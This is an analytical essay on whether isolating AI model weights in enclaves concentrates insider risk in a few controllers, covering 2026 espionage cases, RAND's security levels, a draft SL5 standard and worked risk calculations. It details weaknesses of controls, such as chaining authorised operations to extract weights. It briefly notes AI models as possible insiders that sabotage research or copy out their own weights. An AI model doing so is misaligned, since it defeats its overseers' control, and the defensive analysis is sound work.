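In January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the French cryptocurrency wallet company Ledger, and his partner from their home in central France. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from another co-founder. The demand alerted the police, who freed Balland the next day and found his partner tied up in a vehicle soon afterwards. Somebody had paid part of the ransom, but the authorities traced and froze most of that money. Balland had left Ledger several years before, so the kidnappers evidently cared more about whom he knew and what people would pay for him than about any authority he still had.

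Kidnapping works for stealing cryptocurrency because one person can transfer a fortune in minutes while the kidnappers wait. Most people who control an enclave could not hand over model weights that way. Someone coerced into making a malicious change would have to go to work, get the change past reviewers and behave normally for days, with many chances to ask for help. A sole policy administrator who could release the key from a laptop is more like a cryptocurrency owner, although terabytes of weights would still take time to move. For everyone else, a quiet threat against a relative is a more realistic danger than kidnapping. Stolen weights are also harder to sell than cryptocurrency, which should deter ordinary criminals.

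### Espionage and security at AI companies in 2026

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and whom the company fired. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

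Those events are undisputed, but most of the rest is allegation. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had no authority to use the room, that cameras filmed him near it on several dates, and that he left a bag in the office containing a second, identical recorder. *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (Information Age, 2026) reports that they also accuse him of asking AI chatbots for the locations of meeting rooms and the calendars of the company's leaders. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (ABC News, 2026) describes court filings alleging that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. When those filings appeared in October, prosecutors had not said what he wanted the recordings for.

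Much of the legal argument so far has been about whether he would flee. Prosecutors stressed that he had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the day after his arrest. His lawyers answered that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for paternity leave. They also said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to have his citizenship interview.

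The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, first kept Alfozan in jail, troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate offered to pay the entire bond, whatever the amount. On 24 November he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told him that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for the Saudi government. Prosecutors objected that this treated their investigation as finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting. The next day they asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release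 of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December.

No court had decided by then whether Alfozan planted the recorder, and nobody had charged him with espionage. OpenAI also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, though, they support the point about identifying people, because an engineer with no special authority could find out where the company's leaders met and what was in their calendars. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to work out which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. A recruiter could use the same tool to find out who approves changes to the key-release policy.

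Some former OpenAI employees said the bugging did not surprise them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) relies on five unnamed people, who said complaints to management and the board went back to before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Staff had warned that foreign governments could get sensitive technical information fairly easily. Most of the company's code was in one shared repository, and anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search all of it.

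OpenAI disputes part of this account, telling the reporters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls and that the shared repository does not contain weights. Two of the unnamed sources said the company was changing, and one said that in August the executive in charge of the effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Readers cannot check the sources' names or motives, and the sources may not know about recent controls. Even so, their accounts cast doubt on one assumption behind isolation, that a company can easily keep secret who its controllers are and how their code works.

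AI companies seem to take the risk of spies recruiting their staff seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, other employees cannot enter the building where its superintelligence researchers work, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

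Constantin reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, says people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted it and that it expects more of them. The company also warns that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so this warning is weak evidence that anyone has tried to pressure employees. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened. However, Anthropic does not say who the applicants were. They may have wanted a salary or any access they could get, and nothing published suggests that they wanted a controller's job.

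In April 2026 a man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at a house in San Francisco and tried to set fire to a related business, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he had travelled there to kill the chief executive of a major AI company, but do not suggest that he wanted access to anything. The attack is relevant only because it shows that a stranger can find the home of a well-known person in AI, and an engineer who controls a key has much less protection than a chief executive.

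None of this shows that an attacker has ever targeted the people who control an AI company's enclave. There may have been few such people, since leading developers have not said that they use enclaves to keep weights from their own staff. The evidence from 2026 indicates that outsiders want what these companies have and that some try to get in through employees.

### Whether isolation creates this power or exposes it

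Supporters of isolation can reply that the controllers already had this power. The engineers who wrote the serving software, ran the builds and administered the cloud accounts could reach the weights before anyone installed an enclave, and a foreign service could have recruited them then. Isolation removed other people's access without giving the controllers any more. If a company finds that four people could release its models, that was probably true, or nearly true, before isolation, and the company now knows whom to protect.

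This is right about most of the roles. Someone who can hide an output in enclave code could also have hidden one in ordinary serving code, which fewer people would probably have read. It is less clearly right about the policy administrator. When copies of the weights are scattered across many systems, no single person may be able to reach all of them. If the company gathers them into one store and encrypts them under one key, whoever controls that key gains access that nobody had before. The enclave does not require this arrangement, so it is the company's choice.

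The reply also leaves out the danger to the controllers themselves. Their power may be the same as before, but an attacker who would once have bribed a server administrator now has a reason to approach them. This can put these few people and their families in more danger even if the company's total risk falls.

Isolation makes controllers more valuable targets mainly for states. A server administrator who wants revenge cannot quickly become a controller, so isolation stops most insiders who volunteer without moving the threat to anyone else. Criminals who want quick money will probably look for easier data elsewhere, such as the customer records they bought at Coinbase. But a state that wants a particular model has the patience that the attackers showed at Natanz, and it will study the controllers if they are the only way in.

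A smaller group is in some ways harder to recruit from, even for a state. A group of 300 employees is likely to include someone with gambling debts or a grudge, and a recruiter can choose the most vulnerable, but a group of ten may include nobody like that. If one of the ten reports a strange approach, the company can also warn the other nine the same afternoon. These advantages help against bribery. They help less against a recruiter with a good cover story, since the target may see nothing to report, and hardly at all against a threat to somebody's children.

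A developer could settle part of the dispute for itself by listing what each controller could do before isolation and what they can do now. If nobody can do more than before, the enclave has only made an old problem visible. If one person can now decrypt every model, the company has created a new target. It could make that person a less valuable target by using different keys for different models and putting different people in charge of them.

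## What the RAND security levels assume about insiders

Protecting a few people whom a foreign state wants to recruit is expensive, and each AI company has to decide how much protection is enough. The best-known guide is the scale RAND published in 2024, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the attackers a company's system should be able to stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5, and lists measures that would probably stop them. The scale first covers insiders at SL3 and enclaves at SL4.

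### How RAND built the levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, or 31 by the count in their conclusion. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, and most of the others came from government or the security industry. Only two specialized in insider threats.

RAND first sorted attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation. A leading cybercrime gang might have ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. A standard operation by a capable state might have 100 people, a year and $10 million, while a top-priority operation might have 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. RAND put insiders in the same class as the gangs. An insider has far fewer resources than a gang but much better access, and defending against either takes a similar investment.

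That grouping fits a disgruntled volunteer better than a controller who works for a foreign intelligence service, because the controller combines an insider's access with a state's resources. A $10 million bribe would use up the whole budget of a standard state operation but only 1% of the budget of a top-priority one.

The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. The experts then estimated how often each kind of attacker would succeed. They gave bribery and extortion a 60–80% chance of success when used by the best gangs or in standard state operations, and more than 80% in top-priority state operations. They gave a gang at most a 20% chance of placing its own candidate in a sensitive job, and a standard state operation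 40–60%.

These figures assume an average technology company with only SL1 security, and the experts counted any success that brought the thief closer to the weights. The scores are also rough averages, and the experts' opinions about human intelligence operations varied widely. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how often a state would get weights through a controller at a company with enclaves.

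Finally, the researchers assigned each security measure to a level. In principle, this was the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance of carrying out the attack the measure is meant to stop, though the experts' advice could change the placement. RAND calls the lists benchmarks and warns that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They cover theft and copying of weights, but not sabotage.

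### The insider measures, level by level

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures that affect insiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None aimed at insiders, but weights stay on servers and nobody can edit the logs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Caps on access; two approvals for sensitive code; screening every six months |
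| SL4 | Standard operations by capable states | Enclaves; at least 24 hours to review code; a Personnel Reliability Program |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Limits built into hardware; keys nobody can recover; no one works alone; personal protection |

#### SL2

RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks for a company that stops at that level. Some SL2 measures are still a first step toward controlling insiders. The company keeps its decryption keys in a key-management system, searches its network for stray copies of the weights, and records every "sensitive interaction" in a log that nobody can edit. That term covers direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security, so it includes nearly everything a controller does.

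#### SL3

At SL3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly on an ordinary machine. They must use functions that the security team has certified, a server that limits output, or a room with an isolated network. RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the output-limited servers, up to 50 to use the isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. Each full copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

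If nobody belonged to more than one of these groups, SL3 would leave 170 people with some kind of special access. That may be fewer than a leading developer had in 2024, but it is far more than a team of ten controllers. RAND also doesn't cap how many people can change the code that handles the weights.

The output limits work best against one person acting alone. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 GB, at which rate one researcher would need more than 80 years to extract a 1 TB model. But a thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is a tenth of the full size or less. One researcher could take 100 GB in a little over eight years, while ten working together could do it in ten months. A hacker who controlled ten researchers' accounts could do it just as fast, which is one reason to cap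 the number of accounts and watch for unusual use.

At least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, and RAND insists that nobody should be able to bypass this rule, for example with a software feature that forces a change through. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect. The company runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to the weights or "any sensitive systems." It also hires outside testers and gives them employee credentials to look for what a dishonest employee could do.

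#### SL4

The experts wanted enclaves at SL4 even though the technology for AI chips was not ready in 2024. RAND requires more of an enclave than most products provide. The enclave has to resist physical attacks, generate the key to the weights itself and never release it. It may run only signed code that has been specified and audited in advance, and that code may output only the model's answers.

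A change to the code that handles the weights has to wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. RAND explains that an attacker with access to several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The delay gives those employees, and anyone else who can see the change, time to object. It is less useful against two dishonest reviewers unless a third person is looking at the change.

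At SL4, the rules for physical access are stricter than the rules for changing code. Neither one person nor two people together can physically reach the protected machines without further approval, so RAND evidently took the possibility of two people conspiring seriously. But two people can still approve a change to sensitive code, as at SL3. Two corrupt employees would therefore be more useful to a recruiter on the enclave team than in the data centre.

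Other SL4 measures would make controllers harder to find and pressure. The company keeps important details of its weight security secret and runs some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. It vets investors in case one tries to demand access. Employees also know how to report suspected misuse to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. This is one of the few measures in the benchmarks that address a dishonest executive, but it depends on a subordinate recognising a bad order and being willing to report it.

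Higher levels also need more security staff. RAND recommends at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount at SL3, whichever is larger, and about 100 people at SL4. Some of them certify the software that handles the weights or run the systems that monitor other employees. A company moving to a higher level could therefore reduce the number of employees who can read the weights while increasing the number who know how to defeat the protection.

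#### SL5

SL5 comes closest to taking power away from controllers. In one of RAND's two storage options, the weights would sit inside a device that could only run or fine-tune the model. The device is modelled on the hardware that banks and certificate authorities use to guard keys. The hardware itself would block any output of the weights, so a corrupt controller could not get them by signing a different program. RAND argues that no individual or group could then reach the weights except through a few fixed operations.

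Somebody would still have to design and build the device, and a designer could add a hidden flaw, but only before manufacture. That would be an improvement over software controls, because an outsider can recruit someone who controls the software at any time. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It expected companies to do training and some research on a completely isolated network instead, where people would still work with the weights.

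SL5 requires a second authorised person to be present whenever anyone uses the system. Lost keys also cannot be recovered. This means there is no recovery administrator for an outsider to bribe, but anyone who can destroy a key can make the data unrecoverable. This may suit a company that fears theft more than sabotage.

Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material receive security guards and counterintelligence support only at SL5. This protection is meant to make them harder to threaten or extort. The experts thought extortion was already likely to work for a criminal gang, so by RAND's own rule some protection should probably begin at SL3. At SL3 and SL4, employees are trained to recognise and report an approach, but the benchmarks do not mention protection for their families or homes. A company that installs enclaves at SL4 could therefore make its controllers more attractive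 targets before it starts to protect them at SL5.

### Whether an audit would catch a dishonest author

RAND requires audited code in the enclave but does not say who should audit it, how long they should spend or what they should be able to find. An audit that finds no obvious way to export the weights could still miss a planted flaw.

RAND is more sceptical about software from outside. At SL4, the company must follow a supply-chain standard called SLSA, which helps establish how software was built, but RAND warns that SLSA does not rule out deliberately malicious code from the supplier. RAND also expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. The company would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own replacement.

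So the assumption about audits is plausible for a small, stable loader but much less so for an image full of outside software. SL3 already includes minimizing external code near the weights, which may improve the audit more than adding another auditor would.

### Whether safeguards fail separately

Two approvals are much safer than one only if whatever corrupts one approver doesn't also corrupt the other. RAND asks that two people approve a change, but not that they report to different managers or work in different teams.

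The RAND report emphasises independence between technical defences. A company should have two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each should still hold if all the others have failed. But the same security team maintains all the layers. If one administrator can edit the key-release policy, switch off an alarm and approve a network connection, then three layers that are independent against an outsider may count as only one against that administrator.

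RAND provides a way to find such problems. The outside testers attack each layer separately and can ask for any access they need. A company could give them a policy administrator's account and see how many layers they can disable with it. This would test its controllers better than an ordinary employee's account would.

### Who receives the strictest screening

The SL4 insider programme has two tiers. The first covers everyone with access to the company's internal network or code, and is similar to the programme the US government requires for handling classified data. The second, stricter tier covers "those with direct access to the weights". It copies the Personnel Reliability Program, under which the US military screens and continuously evaluates people with nuclear weapons duties. RAND wants this tier to include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence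 agencies.

Read literally, that phrase excludes many controllers, because they can do their jobs without reading the weights. If a company isolates its weights successfully, hardly anyone who serves the model still has direct access to them, so the strictest screening could cover a few researchers but miss the people who control the enclave.

The controllers would still get some screening, because the six-month checks from SL3 apply to people with access to sensitive systems, and the first tier of the SL4 programme covers them too. RAND may also have meant the phrase broadly. But its definition of a sensitive interaction lists direct access to the weights separately from access to code and configuration, so a company following the wording carefully could reasonably leave controllers out of the stricter tier. An easy fix would be to apply that tier to anyone who can read the weights or change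 who or what can read them.

### What the experts agreed and disagreed on

Confidential computing, the industry's name for running software in enclaves, was one of only two points about defences on which RAND found "overwhelming agreement" among experts. The other was the need for modern, well-run security infrastructure. The experts thought that using confidential computing correctly would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term. They also increasingly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

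RAND's published interview questions broadly cover attacks, defences and their costs, but none is about who would control an enclave or whether those people would become targets. Support for enclaves in the interviews is therefore not a judgement about whether they concentrate insider risk, since an expert could strongly support enclaves and still worry about their administrators.

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number aggressively, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argued that safer interfaces make a cut less disruptive, because researchers can keep doing most of their work without being able to copy the weights. The caps of 100, 50 and 20 look like a compromise between the two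 sides.

That compromise is reasonable for people who use the weights, but it does not settle how many people should control the enclave. A company could let 100 researchers run limited experiments and give five people power over the key-release policy. Any of the researchers might misuse their quota, but an outsider who wanted all the weights would have only the five administrators to try to recruit.

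Experts disagreed more about the highest security levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts also agreed more about which measures to include than about which would contribute most to security. A company therefore can't use RAND's levels to determine how much of its SL4 protection would remain if the enclave worked perfectly but the personnel measures failed.

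### The SL5 Standard of 2026

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it. Personnel security is one of its five areas of work, along with hardware, software, facilities and support that cuts across all of them.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. It had about 40 members in May 2025, according to *Security* (2025), a talk by one of its leaders, and its technical group alone had 100 by March 2026. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft, version 0.1, which concentrates on measures that take years to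 prepare. Thiergart's team is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres with leading developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

The draft uses "enclave" differently. Its Weight Enclave is an isolated network inside a single building, where staff train, run and study models. Only tested and signed code can run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Protected chips provide a further barrier inside the enclave.

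Every job at the company gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of the weights.

| Tier | Screening and monitoring | Obligations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form modelled on the US government's; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
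| SenL-3 | More thorough checks and closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with references | Give notice of travel; accept rules on dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Adds intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Thiergart and colleagues partly close the gap in RAND's wording. They assign tiers according to access to protected models and to "security-critical infrastructure", so a policy administrator can belong in a high tier without being able to read any weights. But they describe the top tier in terms of weight custodians and leave the detailed definitions to a separate document. A company following the draft would still have to decide whether the people who write the enclave's code or sign its releases count as custodians.

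The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest, or sooner if monitoring raises a concern. Both intervals are longer than the six months RAND recommends at SL3, two levels lower. More intensive monitoring may make up for the difference, but the comparison shows how little agreement there is on what counts as adequate screening.

Two people must authorise important operations on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The system should enforce this technically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Thiergart and colleagues say this matters more because private companies' vetting may fail against a sophisticated adversary. They doubt that a company can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help. They also have not settled how to screen foreign citizens or how much monitoring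 is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

The rules for buildings could make the trusted group larger. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without a SenL-5 escort, so even a SenL-4 engineer needs one the whole time, as does a visiting technician. Two authorised people must always be present. A data centre that needed people in those areas day and night might require eight or ten SenL-5 employees to cover the shifts, and a company with several sites could need dozens. Such a company would be wise to keep their authority to enter a room separate from authority over keys and code.

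The draft also gives one official considerable power. The company's own chief security officer or a site security manager certifies that a facility meets the standard, though Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that self-certification may not provide meaningful assurance. An outsider who recruited that official might not need to overcome the protections the standard requires, because the official could certify a facility that fell short.

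Thiergart and colleagues also warn that, even when code must be approved in advance, an attacker may be able to extract the weights by combining several authorised operations that are each harmless alone. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this, so an auditor could approve every operation correctly and still miss the theft. To prevent it, the chip could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the company could restrict the chip to larger blocks of code already tested in combination.

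The draft counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model could try to sabotage research or copy out its own weights. Many defences against state attackers, such as physical limits on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, would also help against this threat. Version 0.1 has no measures designed specifically for it.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviews placed both companies "at or just below level three" of five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and identifies the scale as RAND's. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise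 Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says both companies fell below level three. A commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes leading AI companies as broadly equivalent to security level three (SL3).

The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters here because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. Anthropic reportedly says in its August risk report that no leading developer defends against sophisticated insiders. RAND's example of an SL3 insider is a senior member of the research team, who would presumably count as sophisticated. If Anthropic is right, no leading developer fully meets SL3, even if it defends well against criminal hackers.

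RAND puts gangs and insiders at the same level, so a company with excellent network security and weak controls on its own staff could receive the same rating as one with the opposite strengths. To judge insider risk, an outside reviewer would need to know how many people fall under each of the three SL3 caps and how many can change the code or the key-release policy.

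## Whether fewer people with more power means less risk: a worked calculation

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access to the weights. A simple calculation can show how much such a cut would protect against different kinds of insider. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones for an AI company.

### Insiders who volunteer

Suppose each person who can read the weights has the same small chance, p, of deciding to steal them in a given year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One person stays honest with probability 1 − p, and all N people stay honest with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them turns is therefore:

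1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1% and 1,000 people can read the weights, the chance is about 63% a year. If isolation leaves 20 controllers who are exactly as honest as everyone else, it falls to about 2%. (Twenty is also the largest number of people RAND would allow to make copies at SL3.)

The total would return to 63% if each of the 20 had a yearly chance of about 4.9%, which is about 49 times the original. The multiple is close to 50 because the group is 50 times smaller, and it would be similar for any small value of p. A company would have to choose its controllers very badly to cancel the gain, so the case for isolation as a defence against volunteers is strong.

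Even a small yearly chance of theft adds up. In an interview with Stanford News (2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan called insider threats in national security organisations "low-probability, high-consequence events". If each of twenty controllers had a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in any given year, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one became a thief within ten years. Any one model will be out of date long before then, but the same people may guard its successors.

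Controllers may also differ from the average employee. A company can choose them carefully, which should lower p, but security staff are not always more honest than their colleagues. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Without the share of employees who were guards, we can't tell whether guards stole at a higher rate than their colleagues, but the figure is still a good reason not to assume that a controller's p is close to zero.

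### Insiders whom somebody recruits

A foreign intelligence service has a limited number of officers and cover stories. Suppose it can make m approaches a year, each with a chance s of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − s)^m, which doesn't depend on the number of employees. Five approaches with a 2% chance each give about 9.6%, whether the service chooses its targets from 1,000 people or from 20.

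In practice, the size of the group affects s, because a recruiter with more people to choose from can look for those most likely to agree. Suppose one employee in a hundred has a serious debt or grudge, and the recruiter succeeds with 20% of these people and 2% of everyone else. A group of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. If the recruiter could find and approach five, the chance of at least one success would be 67%. A group of 20 would probably contain none, and the chance of at least one success in five approaches, averaged over groups of that size, would be 13%.

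But a small group is easier to identify and study. If a year of research on each controller raised the success rate per approach from 2% to 10%, five approaches would have a 41% chance of producing at least one recruit. The comparison depends on whether the service is better at finding vulnerable people in a large group or at recruiting particular individuals. The 67% figure is a high estimate, because the recruiter would have to learn about the private lives of hundreds of employees to find the right five.

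A small team can also end a recruitment campaign early, because everyone is easy to warn. Suppose each approach has a 2% chance of success, 30% of the people who refuse report it, and the first report stops the campaign. The chance that a campaign of up to five approaches succeeds is then 5.4%, compared with 9.6% if nobody reports.

The number of approaches may not stay at five either. ProtectUK, a British police website with security advice for organisations, warns that recruiting insiders becomes more attractive as physical and cyber defences improve. After isolation, a state that could once hack an administrator's account might spend its hacking budget on recruitment instead. If it approached each of the 20 controllers once, with a 2% chance of success each time, it would have a 33% chance of recruiting at least one.

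The table combines volunteers and recruits to show how much the risk depends on p, which is how often people volunteer. Only p varies. The recruiter always makes five approaches, each with a 2% chance of success. The last column shows how high the success rate per approach would have to be among controllers to cancel the benefit of isolation.

| Yearly chance that each person volunteers | At least one insider among 1,000 people | At least one insider among 20 people | Success rate that would cancel the gain |
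| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 66.8% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| 0.01% | 18.2% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.001% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 2.2% |

In the top row, isolation removes most of the risk, and the recruiter would have to become almost ten times as successful to restore it. In the bottom row, there were hardly any volunteers to remove, so isolation would leave the company worse off if the recruiter did slightly better against controllers than against ordinary employees.

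It is hard to say which row is closest to reality. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used much the same formula to estimate how long a large group could keep a secret. He used three real scandals to estimate the yearly chance that any one person would expose them, which ranged from about 0.0004% for the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed to about 0.025% for flawed forensic work at the FBI. The illustrative 0.1% is above this range.

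But Grimes meant these estimates as minimums and deliberately used the largest plausible number of people. For the NSA, he counted all 30,000 staff. Counting only the 1,000 or so system administrators would raise that estimate thirtyfold, to about 0.012%. His figures also describe people who exposed a secret, often because they thought their employer was doing wrong. Selling weights to a foreign government is a different decision, and there is no obvious way to convert one rate into the other.

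### Adding the damage each insider can do

So far we have assumed that every corrupt insider can do the same amount of damage. Suppose instead that a corrupt controller can do five times as much as a corrupt server administrator, perhaps because one enclave program loads several models. If the damage from each insider adds up, the 20 controllers would be as dangerous as the original 1,000 people once each controller was ten times as likely to become corrupt as each of those people. The break-even multiple falls from about 50 to 10, which is still a large margin.

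Adding up the damage from every theft may overstate the danger of the larger group. With 1,000 people and a p of 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that two or more will steal weights in the same year, and the second thief may do little extra harm if the first has already sold the same weights. If only the first theft counts, the multiple falls further, from 49 to about 7. The right figure is probably between 7 and 10, since two thieves could take different models or sell to different countries.

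Recruits change the result more than this choice does. Take the damage from one corrupt administrator as the unit. Before isolation, the expected damage in a year is Np from volunteers plus ms from recruits. With n controllers left, each able to do h times the damage, it becomes h(np + ms). Isolation reduces expected damage only if

Np + ms > h(np + ms)

With 1,000 people, 20 controllers, fivefold damage and the same recruiter as before, isolation lowers expected damage from 1.1 units to 0.6 if p is 0.1%. If p is 0.01%, isolation raises it from 0.2 units to 0.51. Expected damage is the same with or without isolation when p is about 0.044%.

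That result assumes that the controllers' extra power is new. If the same 20 people could already do five times the damage before isolation, a competent recruiter would already have been pursuing them. With a p of 0.01%, the expected damage would then fall modestly, from about 0.61 units before isolation to 0.51 after. Fivefold damage therefore counts against isolation only if the company has given controllers new power, or if isolation redirects recruiters who would otherwise have settled for somebody less powerful.

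### Adding copies outside the enclave

The calculation also assumes that everyone except the controllers loses access. If 200 researchers keep plaintext copies for their experiments, 220 people can still steal weights. With a p of 0.1%, the chance that at least one does so is about 20%, ten times the chance for the controllers alone. If all 1,000 employees can open a recent research copy, the chance stays at 63%, and the enclave does not reduce the risk from volunteers.

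Leaving these copies in place would make the controllers less attractive to a recruiter, but the weights would be no safer, because the recruiter could choose the weakest of 200 researchers instead. The company would gain most by dealing with the copies first. Cutting the number of researchers from 200 to 50 would lower the chance of a volunteer from about 20% to 7%, while halving the number of controllers would lower it only to 19%.

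N stays roughly the same for theft of the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, because an enclave around the weights does not protect that know-how.

### What convicted spies show about volunteers and recruits

The balance between volunteers and recruits matters a great deal, and the best public source of figures on it is a series of reports by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, part of the US Defense Department. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, examined 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most had been convicted, but she also included people who fled, died or made a deal before trial if the evidence against them was clear.

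| When the person began | Volunteers | Recruits | Of the recruits, recruited by a foreign intelligence service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1979 | 34 (51%) | 33 (49%) | 26 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 (64%) | 27 (36%) | 15 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 (59%) | 27 (41%) | 16 |

Of the 207 people whose route into espionage was known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, friends 22 and relatives eight. Herbig found that coercion was a strong motive only among people who began spying before 1980, and for just 7% of them. Threats against a controller's family are possible, but most of the recruits in her data spied for other reasons.

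In *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (2019), Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues studied 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material without permission. They counted 47 volunteers and 24 recruits. Nine of the 83 had sought a particular job in order to steal, which makes planted insiders uncommon but not negligible. The same research centre produced both studies and many of the cases overlap, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

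Recruited insiders are less common in ordinary crime. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers American cases of fraud, sabotage, misuse and theft of intellectual property, mostly from federal criminal courts. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, or 14%, and competitors had recruited or induced only 29. An AI company faces both kinds of threat, but foreign intelligence officers are the most likely to pursue a controller, so Herbig's figures are probably the better guide to that danger.

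Her figures also allow a calculation without guessing p, m or s. Suppose spies at an AI company would have the same mix of volunteers and recruits as her 207 spies, and isolation cuts the number of people with access from 1,000 to 20. The 120 volunteers would fall in proportion, to two or three. If recruiters did as well as before, all 87 recruits would remain, and the total would fall by 57%. People recruited by friends and relatives arguably belong with the volunteers, because a smaller group has fewer friends and relatives who might recruit its members. If their number fell in the same proportion, the total would fall by 71%.

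So with the mix in Herbig's data, isolation would be clearly worthwhile if every insider did the same damage. The advantage would disappear if the remaining insiders did, on average, 2.3 times as much damage in the first version or about 3.5 times as much in the second. A fivefold increase would more than erase it in either version, provided that the controllers' power was new.

### Why caught spies are a biased sample

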